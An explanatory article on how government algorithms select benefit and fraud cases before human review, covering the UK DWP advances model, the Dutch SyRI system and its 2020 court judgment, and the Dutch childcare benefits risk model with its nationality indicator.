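# Automated case selection and information filtering: how algorithms settle outcomes before a human decides

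## How a case can be settled before a person looks at it

Public agencies receive more benefit claims, tax returns, travellers and intercepted messages than their staff can examine, and many agencies now use software to choose among them. Case selection means choosing cases from a larger pool for an official to investigate, audit, stop or patrol. Information filtering means choosing which facts, documents or messages reach the person who decides. Both happen before the official forms a view. When the software passes over a case, the agency pays the claim, accepts the return or leaves the message unread without waiting for an official's decision.

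One fairly well documented system handles advances on Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age. A new claimant who needs money before the first regular payment can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance and repay it later. A machine-learning model, trained on the outcomes of past requests, estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. If the estimate is low and none of DWP's other fraud controls flags the request, DWP typically pays it the same day. If the estimate is high, a DWP employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. Claimants approved this way typically get the money a day after asking. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's own assessment of whether the tool treats groups of claimants fairly, gives these median times for April 2024 to March 2025.

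Nobody at DWP looked at the first request. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's December 2025 entry for the tool in the government's public register of algorithms, states that all payment decisions "are made by a human". The same entry compares the wait for referred requests with the wait for requests that "are approved automatically". Both statements can be true only if approving a request that the tool did not flag does not count as a payment decision.

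### Four stages, two of them automated

A framework from research on how people work with machines helps to show where the first request's outcome became fixed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided such work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, and they offered the model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

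In the advances system, the benefit computer passes live claim data to the model (acquiring information), and the model turns the data into a probability (analysing it). DWP says the software stops there, with no automated decision-making and a human intervention every time. This is accurate for the second claimant. For the first, the result of the analysis also determined that the third stage, selecting a decision, would happen without an official. A standing rule to pay unless something flags the request selected the decision, and the payment system carried it out. People at DWP wrote the rule, but nobody considered the facts of this request.

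The first two stages also affect the second claimant. An employee who opens a file from a fraud queue has a reason to be suspicious before reading it. DWP tries to counter this by mixing in some requests that the model rated as low risk. It also does not tell the employee the risk rating or that the model produced the referral. These precautions are sensible, but they only help people whose requests an employee opens.

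The pattern also appears outside British benefits. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, found a large subset of tools described as helping staff prioritise their work. Analysts still choose whether to escalate a case, open an investigation or dismiss an alert, but computer-generated signals have already shaped their options. The study places this change in "upstream moments of attention-setting", meaning whatever determines what an analyst looks at first. It relies on agencies' descriptions of their own tools, which are good evidence of what the tools are for but weaker evidence of how staff behave when using them.

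### From the pool to the stored result

Selection systems differ in detail, but most follow the same sequence: a pool, a filter, a score, a cut-off, human review, an outcome and a stored result.

The pool is every case that the agency could have selected. Its size depends on which records the agency holds or can link, and some agencies have done a lot to enlarge it, as the Dutch government did when it combined databases in a system called SyRI. A filter then removes cases by fixed rules before any scoring takes place. An agency might leave out claims below a certain value, or claims that another check has already caught. Filters get little attention because they look like routine administration, yet a case that a filter removes cannot be selected, however odd it looks. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, while Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights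 at Risk* cites internal documents showing that the model scores almost a million claims a year. The difference may be a sign of filtering, but the two figures may not cover the same twelve months.

A risk score is a number that ranks a case by how likely it is to show what the agency is looking for. The cut-off is the score or rank above which the agency selects a case, and a flag marks a case above it. Agencies set cut-offs in two main ways. DWP's advances model flags claimants whose score is above a set threshold, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. For Housing Benefit, a rent subsidy that local councils administer, selection works from a ranked list. DWP scores the councils' caseloads and pays councils to carry out full reviews of high-risk claims. If a council has fewer separately identified high-risk cases than its funding covers, DWP advises it to consider taking the "next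 highest risk score cases" until it has used the funded capacity.

Staffing largely determines the cut-off on a ranked list of this kind. A claimant's file can cross the cut-off without changing, because the council won more funding or because riskier claims joined the list when DWP refreshed it that month.

In human review, an official examines a selected case before consequences follow, but a flag can itself have a consequence before the review. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the DWP pausing payment as soon as a high score triggers a flag. The pause is brief for most claimants whom an employee then approves.

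The agency stores the outcome of each review (approve, decline, investigate further), and the Guardian's diagram shows that outcome going back into the algorithm. DWP counts a referral as correct when the employee refused the payment. The system therefore treats an employee's refusal as "fraud", so its data include employees' mistakes, whether they refused a legitimate request or approved a fraudulent one. Requests that nobody examined produce no verdict, so the agency learns the true outcome only for the cases it chose, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

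### Leaving a case alone

The default outcome is what happens to a case that nobody examines. If nobody examines them, a benefit claim is usually paid, a tax return is accepted, and a traveller walks through the airport without being stopped. Because the default is so often what the person wanted, it is easy to think that no decision was made.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has changed what happens when no official examines a request for a Universal Credit advance. It used to require all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances, before it paid an advance, so an unexamined request went unpaid. Now an unexamined request is paid, which means the same claimant with the same facts can get a different outcome under the two processes.

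Leaving a request unflagged can be called a decision because the model scores every request individually, using the same kinds of data, and sends each down one of two routes. The unflagged request therefore receives individual treatment, though not from a person. By contrast, a traffic officer who pulls over one car has not decided anything about the hundreds that drove by, because the officer never considered them. Whether the model's selection is an automated decision under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, is a separate question of law.

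The default outcome does not always favour the person concerned. *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a 2026 release from the Public Accounts Committee, the committee of MPs that examines public spending, puts benefit overpayments in 2024–25 at £9.5 billion, or 3.3% of benefit expenditure. It also reports that people missed out on about £3.7 billion because they had not told DWP of a change in their circumstances, often a disability that had worsened. A review could lead an official to notice that such a person's payment is too low. But a selector that ranks claims by the chance of overpayment will tend to pass these people by, and by default they will go on receiving too little.

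### A worked example

A hypothetical agency has 100,000 claims, of which 5,000 are wrong, and its staff can check 1,000. Software ranks the claims, and the staff check the top 1,000 and find errors in 300. For simplicity, a check in this example always reveals an error if there is one.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not checked | 4,700 | 94,300 | 99,000 |
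| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The hit rate, which statisticians call precision, is the share of selected cases in which the check finds what the agency sought. Here it is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. A miss is a case that the agency should have selected but did not, and here there are 4,700. The hit rate describes only the top row of the table, so an agency could accurately report 30% while missing 94% of the errors in its caseload.

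Most of those misses result from the limit on checks rather than from the software. With capacity for 1,000 checks, a flawless selector would have a hit rate of 100% and still leave 4,000 wrong claims unexamined. Selection also barely changes the error rate in the unchecked group because the group is so large. The rate is 4.7% among the 99,000 unchecked claims, against 5% in the whole pool. All 99,000, right or wrong, get the default outcome without anyone examining them.

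A hit rate of 30% may be too high for benefit reviews. DWP runs Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit claims and is testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. At that rate, the agency in the example would find 210 errors and review 790 people whose claims were correct.

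### The case for targeting

The same numbers also support using the selector. Since 5% of all claims are wrong, the agency could have expected to find about 50 errors if it had drawn its 1,000 claims at random. To find 300, it would have had to check about 6,000 claims and trouble roughly 5,700 people whose claims were correct. The selector found as many with 700 needless checks. An agency that has to check some claims but can't check them all therefore has a strong reason to prefer the ranked list.

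DWP argues that targeting its checks puts staff time where the risk is and leaves most honest applicants alone. It rejects doing nothing about fraud in advances. Some 18 months after the department opened online applications for advances, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. DWP also rejects demanding evidence from every applicant before paying, because it considers this inefficient for itself and an extra step for every legitimate claimant.

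To show that the targeting works, DWP compares the model's referrals with a random sample. Staff receive some randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk, and the department combines these "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk ones. It then compares the share of fraud among the model's referrals with the share in the combined sample, and finds the model 2.9 times more effective. The phrase "in equal proportions" is ambiguous. If half the sample were high-risk requests, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the sample would have at least half the fraud rate of the high-risk group. So DWP presumably drew the same fraction from each group, which would make the sample resemble all scored requests.

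On that reading, 2.9 is a real gain over chance, though a smaller one than in the worked example. If the agency with 100,000 claims had a selector that found errors at 2.9 times the chance rate, it would find errors in 145 of 1,000 checks and none in the other 855.

How much money this saves is less clear. Peter Schofield, then DWP's permanent secretary, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years through the rejection of around 7,000 high-risk requests, or at most about £700 a request. Trendall calculates that this is some 2,300 rejections a year, under 0.2% of the advances that DWP paid in 2024–25. Estimated losses on advances fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 to between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, but Schofield credited considerably more of the prevention to the department's controls as a whole than to the model. DWP has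 not said what the model cost to build and run. These figures do not refute the case for targeting, which concerns the best use of a fixed number of checks, but they leave open how much this model contributes.

The other half of the argument, that fewer innocent people are checked, holds for claimants overall but may not hold for each group. According to DWP's fairness assessment, the model referred applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but once referred, the older applicants were only 0.58 times as likely to be refused payment by an employee. Older applicants were therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to undergo a check that found nothing. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected for these ages, but kept it in service and said it would retrain it.

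## Building the pool: linked databases and the Dutch SyRI system

DWP's advances model scores people who have just asked for money, so its pool exists before the software runs. The Dutch government, by contrast, had to build a pool for its Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI, roughly "risk indication system"). SyRI combined records that several agencies already held, mostly about residents of a chosen area, and selected people and companies for a fraud investigation. The Hague District Court stopped it in 2020. The court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes the procedure in detail, although the State kept the risk model secret even from the judges.

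### How joining records produces suspects

Suppose that a municipality pays a woman social assistance as a single householder while the tax administration pays her the healthcare allowance for married couples. Each file looks normal to the agency that holds it, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares them. The State gave the court this kind of mismatch as an example of what could point to a discrepancy. An agency working alone can select only cases that look wrong in its own records, but linking the files expands the pool to everyone whose entries in one file might disagree with their entries in another.

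Linking databases also brings in mismatches unrelated to fraud. One register may record a divorce months before another does, and two benefit schemes may define a household differently. A late update and a false statement can look the same in the linked data.

Dutch agencies were linking files for this purpose well before SyRI had a legal basis. In a 2005 project named Waterproof, they checked the living situation of social assistance recipients in 65 municipalities by comparing water companies' consumption figures with household data from the water boards. Very low consumption could suggest that a claimant lived elsewhere. After the data protection authority criticised the project, the social security investigation service moved the work into a closed environment called the "black box", where it also developed risk profiles until 2010. An amendment to the SUWI Act, which governs the agencies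 for work and income, gave SyRI a statutory basis from January 2014.

### Who could ask for a project, and with which data

SyRI projects were open to municipalities, the employee insurance agency UWV, the Social Insurance Bank, the tax administration, the immigration service and supervisors such as the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate. Two or more of them formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI for a particular project. Their request had to specify the aim, the participants, the data each would supply, and the indicators and risk model. A steering group of the same kinds of agencies, together with the police and the prosecution service, advised the minister, who went ahead only if there was enough capacity to link the files and analyse the results.

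The rules listed 17 categories of data:

- work, pensions, education funding and duties to return to work
- taxes, property, debts, and benefits or subsidies received
- grounds for excluding someone from a benefit, fines and other sanctions, and history of compliance with the law
- identity details, housing, duties to follow a civic integration programme, and whether a person had health insurance
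- business activities, permits and exemptions

The list was closed, but the court found it hard to think of any personal data that fell outside it. Each project could use only the data it needed, but each participant judged what was needed from its own files, and no independent body reviewed the combined dataset beforehand.

### From files to a risk report

The participants sent their files to the Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. The agency combined the files and replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes, keeping a separate key that linked each code to its owner. Software then compared the coded records with the risk model.

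The State told the court that the model consisted of indicators, links and a cut-off. An indicator was a piece of information that made some circumstance plausible, such as a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year, or several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood combined with many newly registered vehicles. Each indicator earned points, and the participants in a project received no information about anyone whose total stayed below the cut-off.

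When a total reached the cut-off, the foundation used the key to restore the name and sent the data to the ministry. It had to destroy the project files it still held within four weeks. An analysis unit at the Inspectorate then removed the named records it considered false positives and decided which of the rest were worth investigating. The data of anyone it dropped also had to be destroyed within four weeks of the end of the analysis.

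The minister issued a risk report on everyone left. Each report contained a finding of increased risk about a named person or company and the data behind it. It went to the bodies that had asked for the project, and the police and prosecutors could request it. The ministry could keep it in a register for up to two years. The judgment gives both two years and 20 months for how long participants could use the report. An agency could not base an enforcement decision on the report alone, so an official still had to investigate.

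The law did not require anyone to notify the person, though some residents got a letter, as in a project in the Rotterdam neighbourhoods of Bloemhof and Hillesluis. The ministry announced the start of each project in the Government Gazette, and people could ask whether the register held a report about them.

### Choices that came before any name

The codes prevented anyone running the match from singling out an acquaintance or a familiar surname, but they did not affect the earlier choices that shaped the result, the most consequential of which was where to look. Between 2008 and 2014 the steering group oversaw 160 anti-fraud projects, 22 of which used SyRI or a precursor. Of the 21 completed projects, 19 took a "neighbourhood-oriented approach", in which a team investigated several addresses in one area. Five more SyRI projects followed from 2015, four of them with names that refer to neighbourhoods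 in Rotterdam, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. At the hearing the State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

In a hypothetical city with two districts of 10,000 households, 200 households in each district receive a benefit to which they are not entitled. A project in one district could find up to 200 cases there and would find none in the other, even if the software made no mistakes. Officials would then have evidence of fraud in only one district, although both had the same number of cases. The claimants argued that SyRI worked this way, because agencies that looked harder in areas with a bad reputation were more likely to find irregularities there, which in turn confirmed the reputation.

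According to the State, the points for an indicator depended partly on how improbable it was, with rarer indicators scoring higher. Rarity alone is a poor guide to fraud. If 1% of honest households and 1% of dishonest ones rent several garages, renting them is rare but gives no information about honesty. A feature found in 20% of honest households and 60% of dishonest ones is far more common, yet it triples the odds that a household is dishonest. The State said that the Inspectorate had validated the model and that the indicators had proved themselves in practice, which may have dealt with this problem, but the court had no way to check.

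The categories of data could also reveal information that no one had chosen to include in the model. Dutch law requires certain migrants to follow a civic integration programme, so data on that duty are a close proxy for an immigration background. The rules allowed a project to include these data, but it remained secret whether any project did so or gave points for them.

### What the projects found

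The judgment contains no hit rate. The claimants asserted that the projects had produced no results, but the court did not rule on this claim because it held that a state need not prove in advance that such an instrument works.

Better evidence comes from the government itself. According to the explanatory memorandum to a later bill, a paper of the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the State did not appeal because the safeguards were insufficient and nobody had proved the system effective. A government has little reason to concede this about its own anti-fraud programme unless it is true. The lack of proof is surprising, because participants had to report the outcome of every risk report to the ministry within 20 months of a project's start, so that the ministry could evaluate the model and adjust it if necessary. These reports should have provided the figures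 for a hit rate, though even a high rate would have needed a comparison with ordinary checks in the same streets to show that the software worked better.

### The judgment of 5 February 2020

Civil rights organisations brought the case, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The State argued that SyRI only used a simple decision tree to compare existing, factual data and find discrepancies, and that an official examined each discrepancy before anyone took a decision with legal consequences. It said SyRI did not learn from data or predict who might commit an offence. The State also cited earlier Dutch rulings that had accepted file linkage as a way of choosing whom to inspect.

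Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with it only if the interference has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The Hague District Court left open whether the legislation was clear enough to be a proper legal basis. On necessity, it first accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the need was pressing, given uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. It also agreed with the State that government should use new technology against fraud.

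The State lost because the court found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The State had refused to disclose the model and its indicators because people could adapt their behaviour to them, so the court could not establish whether SyRI was the simple comparison that the State described. The court accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining at the time, but noted that the legislation left room for both. The legislation also did not specify which facts could justify a finding of increased risk, or how the Inspectorate made its final selection. People would struggle to contest a risk report about them, and those without a report could not tell whether the agencies had processed their data properly. The court concluded that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and that processing so much data without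 an independent prior review breached the principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation.

The State had some reason to worry about gaming, since a fraudster who knew that garages added points could rent them in someone else's name. The court objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate", which suggests that it might have accepted a confidential model under independent scrutiny. It also rejected the claimants' demand that the State publish the models used in two projects.

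The court also found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though it had no legal effect and did not always lead to an investigation. The court reasoned that agencies could keep and use the report for a long time, and police could obtain it, all without the person's knowledge.

The court's finding that a SyRI report had a significant effect matters for Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions only if they have legal or "similarly significant" effects. The claimants said that removing false positives was not meaningful human involvement, and the State disagreed. The court did not rule on whether a report was an automated decision, or on whether SyRI broke any specific provision of the GDPR, because it could decide the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

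The court saw a real risk that SyRI would make connections based on bias, for instance against people with a low income or an immigration background. It held that nobody could assess from the legislation whether the safeguards neutralised that risk. The Inspectorate's human check did not reassure the court, because how the unit made its selection was not public. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, however, and said that using the system only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate.

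The ruling shows how hard such a system is to challenge. Two individuals had joined the case, but the court declared their claims inadmissible because they had offered no facts suggesting that SyRI had processed their data. Most people could not have supplied such facts, since nobody had to tell residents that a project had used their records. The court could hear the organisations' claims because Dutch law lets them sue on behalf of others.

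### Data sharing since the judgment

The court struck down Section 65 of the SUWI Act and the detailed rules on SyRI, which ended the system. It left in place Section 64, which gives agencies a general power to form alliances and exchange data against fraud, so much of the legal basis for linking files remained.

The Data Processing by Partnerships Act, known by its Dutch initials WGS, has since added to that ground. It took effect on 1 March 2025 and is not a direct substitute for SyRI. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it regulates four existing partnerships in healthcare and security and targets organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets. The four are the Financial Expertise Centre; a unit that traces criminal and unexplained wealth; the regional information and expertise centres; and the care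 and safety houses, which deal with people who have complex problems. The trade publication Computable reported that people are notified when the partners exchange their data, which SyRI's rules did not require.

FNV and the national council of benefit clients, both on the claimants' side in the SyRI case, nevertheless feared that the WGS would lead to new scandals like the one over childcare benefits. The data protection authority opposed several drafts, and parliament passed the act after changes. 1848.nl's *Invoeringstoets Wet gegevensverwerkingen door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs)* (2026) records that on 20 November 2026 the government sent parliament a review by the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners of how the act is working in practice.

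Section 65 stayed on the statute book, although the government described it as a dead letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications. The bill that would repeal it, retroactively to the date of the judgment, is mainly meant to let municipalities, UWV and the Social Insurance Bank find and notify people who may be missing out on a benefit. To do this, they could use personal data and exchange information with bodies such as the tax administration. Enneking (2026) reported in *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening* that the lower house passed the bill on 29 September 2026. Dutch bills also need the Senate's approval.

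This is technically similar to SyRI, because agencies combine files and look for people whose records do not fit together. Selected people get an offer of help and can opt out. But the same joined records could show who is receiving too much. Edgar Mulder, a member of parliament for the PVV party, proposed an amendment allowing agencies to reuse the outreach data for enforcement, within existing legal powers and privacy rules. In a letter of 22 September 2026, the minister advised the house against the amendment, arguing that outreach and enforcement are different purposes (1848.nl, *Appreciatie amendement van het lid Edgar Mulder ter vervanging van nr. 37*, 2026).

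## Scoring claimants: the Dutch childcare benefits model and later welfare systems

Unlike SyRI, where officials chose which indicators earned points, a learned risk model derives its points from past cases. Software compares past applications that staff found correct with those they found incorrect, identifies which recorded features separate the two groups, and scores each new application on those features. The Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax administration and now called Dienst Toeslagen, used such a model from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose which childcare and rent benefit applications its staff would check.

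The model is known mainly because of the childcare benefits scandal. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and the affair brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021. Childcare benefit covers from about a third of a family's registered childcare costs for high incomes to 96% for low ones. The office pays in advance, works out the final entitlement after the year has ended, and reclaims any excess. A family whose application contains a mistake can therefore build up a debt for months without knowing it. The office's director said the model was meant to catch mistakes while the advances were still being paid, so that parents would not face large repayments.

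### How the office trained and used the model

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, describes how the model worked. In 2013 staff drew up a set of indicators and gave the software examples of correct and incorrect applications, mostly ones that colleagues had already checked by hand. The software looked for values of each indicator that separated correct applications from incorrect ones. If errors were more common among parents who lived far from their childcare provider, for instance, it might set a boundary at 10 kilometres. Applications from parents who paid only a small contribution themselves had more errors, so a small contribution added a lot to the score, while some other indicator values lowered it.

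For childcare benefit, the indicators included the type of care, the distance to it, the applicant's income and benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner, and the number and age of the children. For rent benefit, they included the rent, the floor area and the other people living in the home. Training produced a scorecard listing the points for each value of each indicator.

Every month, before paying, the office ran all its draft decisions through the model, which gave each a score between 0 and 1 and scored rent and childcare separately. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The number that staff checked depended on their capacity. An automatic filter then removed applications whose review would have interfered with other work, such as handling an objection or a complaint.

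Accounts differ on how many applications reached staff. An employee told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, that colleagues received the 100 applications with the highest scores. Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits office, said that staff checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below that. Its later study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counted almost 93,000 selected applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. The childcare applications average about 325 a month over roughly 80 monthly runs, so the figure of 100 can describe only part of the period.

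Staff retrained the model from time to time with new examples, though critics and officials called it self-learning. The examples included applications that the model had selected and some that the office had drawn at random. Retraining removed indicators that no longer helped predict errors and gave others more weight. The authority obtained eight scorecards from March 2016 to April 2019, but found that the office had not documented any training before March 2016, so nobody can check from its records what the model gave points for in its first three years.

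### What staff and parents knew

The employee who opened a selected file knew neither the score nor the reasons for it. This kept staff from treating a score of 0.9 as proof, and DWP now withholds its risk ratings for the same reason. But the Dutch employee also could not go straight to the feature that had made the application look risky. If that feature was a long journey to the childminder, a phone call might have cleared it up. Instead, the employee checked the application against the legal requirements and asked the applicant for documents if something seemed wrong.

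While this went on, new applicants received no money, sometimes for several months. People who had reported a change in an existing benefit kept receiving the old amount, and the office held back the increase. Amnesty International says that selection immediately suspended benefit payments. This is true in practice for new applications, but for existing benefits the ministry's more specific account is probably right, because the tax administration had also told the data protection authority that selection delayed payment of the new amount.

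Parents had even less information than staff. Amnesty reports that those who asked which information was wrong or which evidence was missing often got no answer. This mattered because the ministry admitted that the office wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents or when the office failed to record them properly.

### Nationality as a risk factor

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office included it partly because staff had noticed that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more errors. It was also reacting to the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator and, after hearing the office's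 explanation, concluded that the risk rules were not intended to discriminate but could do so in practice.

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, shows how the nationality indicator worked. The model recorded only whether someone was Dutch or not Dutch. It treated someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality as Dutch, and it did not distinguish a Swede from a Ghanaian. On the May 2018 scorecard, one value of the nationality field scored 8 points, as did missing or unknown entries, and the other value scored −1.

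The office's director pointed out that lacking Dutch nationality could never produce a high score without other indicators, but this is a weak defence when staff take cases from the top of a ranked list. A Dutch and a non-Dutch parent with the same income, number of children and childminder would differ by nine points on that scorecard. If the cut-off fell between their scores, only the non-Dutch parent would have to send in documents and wait.

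Benefits offices have a legitimate reason to consider nationality, because foreign nationals qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But according to the authority, the model had no indicator for lawful residence or for whether an EU citizen had registered with a municipality. It used nationality only to predict errors. The authority concluded that this use was unnecessary, because a less intrusive method existed, and discriminatory, because it had no objective justification.

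The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021) fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for using the nationality indicator, using nationality in searches for organised fraud, and storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities until June 2020. The minister accepted the findings and said the indicator should never have been used in this way.

The nationality indicator lost weight over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The benefits office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019 because it no longer had enough predictive value. The ministry suggests that its weight fell because better guidance, some of it in other languages, had helped applicants avoid mistakes. Another possible reason is that the early examples, which came from files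 that staff had chosen to check, included too few correct applications from foreigners.

### Proxies

Deleting a field does not remove the information it carried if other fields are correlated with it. An analysis in April 2022 found that another indicator, "leeftijd-BSN", also had a discriminatory effect. Its name suggests that it measured how long someone had held a Dutch citizen service number. People born in the Netherlands normally get one soon after birth, while immigrants get one after they arrive.

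A hypothetical example shows how strong such a proxy can be. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants are not Dutch, and 600 of them obtained their number recently, compared with 180 of the 9,000 Dutch applicants. Then 77% of the applicants with a recent number are not Dutch. A model that gives points for a recent number would raise the scores of 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 2% of the Dutch applicants, even though it has no field for nationality.

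In late 2019 the office looked at the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit. People without Dutch nationality, city dwellers, single parents and families with an income below €20,000 were overrepresented, as were those with several children in care, using many hours of care or living far from it. The Ministerie van Financiën attributes part of this to demography, since low-income families receive the highest benefits, but does not rule out bias. It also concedes that the office regularly evaluated the model's technical working and yield but did not think enough about its purpose and overall results.

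The parliamentary inquiry that reported in February 2024 was harsher. According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, it found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation. The inquiry also criticised the office for using the model as though it found fraud, when it was built to find applications with errors, which could be honest mistakes.

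### Selection by nationality outside the model

The office also used nationality to search for fraud without using the risk score. From 2013 some of its staff worked in the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a tax administration team that investigated suspected organisers of fraud, such as childminding agencies. When a tip came in, staff pulled data on all the parents connected to it, including their nationalities, because they believed a shared background might point to organised abuse.

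The benefits office sometimes searched well beyond the people in a tip. In January 2014 it received information about 120 to 150 people, many of them Ghanaian, whose tax returns contained false deductions for donations. The returns came from one internet address, and investigators suspected that someone was exploiting these people. The office then requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 people with childcare benefit. It found no clear link between nationality and abuse, and considered location a more likely explanation. A month later, after a tip about two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud case, it listed all 363 Bulgarian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months. It labelled 246 of them risky and decided to write to them. The tax administration later called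 the Ghanaian search disproportionate.

A group could also fall under suspicion because its members used the same childcare provider. In the CAF 11 case, the office stopped the advances of 232 families together. According to the website btw.media, the national ombudsman found in 2017 that the tips justified looking into individual families, but that stopping everyone's payments first was premature. Neither the suspicion nor the stopped payments required a risk score. CAF occasionally looked up the model's scores for people in a tip, but the tax administration said it did not use them to choose its cases.

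The tax administration also kept a list of risk signals about people, the Fraudesignaleringsvoorziening (FSV). It switched the list off in February 2020, after an investigation found that its use broke the GDPR in several ways. The list seems to have had little direct connection with the model. Dienst Toeslagen examined 1,200 files that the model had selected and found that 28 of the applicants had been added to the FSV within a year, compared with 34 in 1,200 files selected by other methods.

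Outsiders had trouble finding out about this. In July 2017 the tax administration told the data protection authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the office's director acknowledged that the statement about the data was wrong and the one about selection incomplete.

### Reclaiming the whole benefit

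Checks were dangerous largely because a small error could lead to a large repayment. Until October 2019, the office often reclaimed a family's whole childcare benefit when the parents could not prove that they had paid all their childcare costs. According to Amnesty, one missing signature on a contract or one late payment of the parents' own contribution was enough.

A hypothetical family has childcare costs of €15,000 and receives a benefit that covers 90% of them, or €13,500. The parents can prove that they paid €14,500 but have lost the receipt for the other €500. A proportional correction would cut the benefit by €450, but under the all-or-nothing rule they would have to repay the full €13,500. Poorer families faced larger debts because the benefit had covered a larger share of their costs.

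A large debt could then count as evidence of bad faith. Parents whom the office labelled with "intent or gross negligence" could not repay in instalments. Amnesty reports that the office automatically applied this label to parents it regarded as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 a year or had to repay more than €3,000. In the example, the missing receipt leads to a debt far above €3,000, but a proportional correction would have left the family far below it.

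The same kind of model selected applications for both childcare and rent benefits. Of the 26,054 childcare applications it selected, 3,085 (11.8%) ended with the label, compared with 612 of the 66,828 rent applications (0.9%). Dienst Toeslagen thinks the automatic threshold may explain the difference.

According to Amnesty International, the tax authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal in 2020 blamed both the law and the way officials applied it, and concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing interpretation on 23 October 2019 and later admitted that it could and should have done so earlier.

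This practice also makes the model's results hard to interpret. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the applications that the model selected. If all of these applications were incorrect, the model's hit rate would be about three times the 21% reported for Universal Credit reviews. But staff might have stopped a benefit only because a parent had not sent a document. The office also used the selected files to train the model further. If it recorded such cases as incorrect applications, the model was learning to select both parents who made mistakes and parents who did not answer letters.

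### Did the model make things worse?

In 2024 Dienst Toeslagen investigated whether people selected by the model had received harsher treatment than people selected in other ways. Staff who had never handled the model's cases examined 2,400 old files, half of them selected by the model. For childcare benefit, the comparison group consisted of applications that a simple rule had sent to staff because the amounts were large. For rent benefit, the comparison group proved unsuitable because staff had often checked the same people shortly before. Two professors reviewed the design and the results.

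| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Files examined | 600 | 600 |
| Office asked for evidence | 448 | 499 |
| No reply or an incomplete one | 221 | 197 |
| Reminder sent after that | 71 | 14 |
| Marked for manual checks on every later change | 233 | 186 |
| Objection or request for revision | 67 | 81 |
| Objection or request upheld | 46 | 51 |
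| Later recognised as a victim (of 500) | 146 | 145 |

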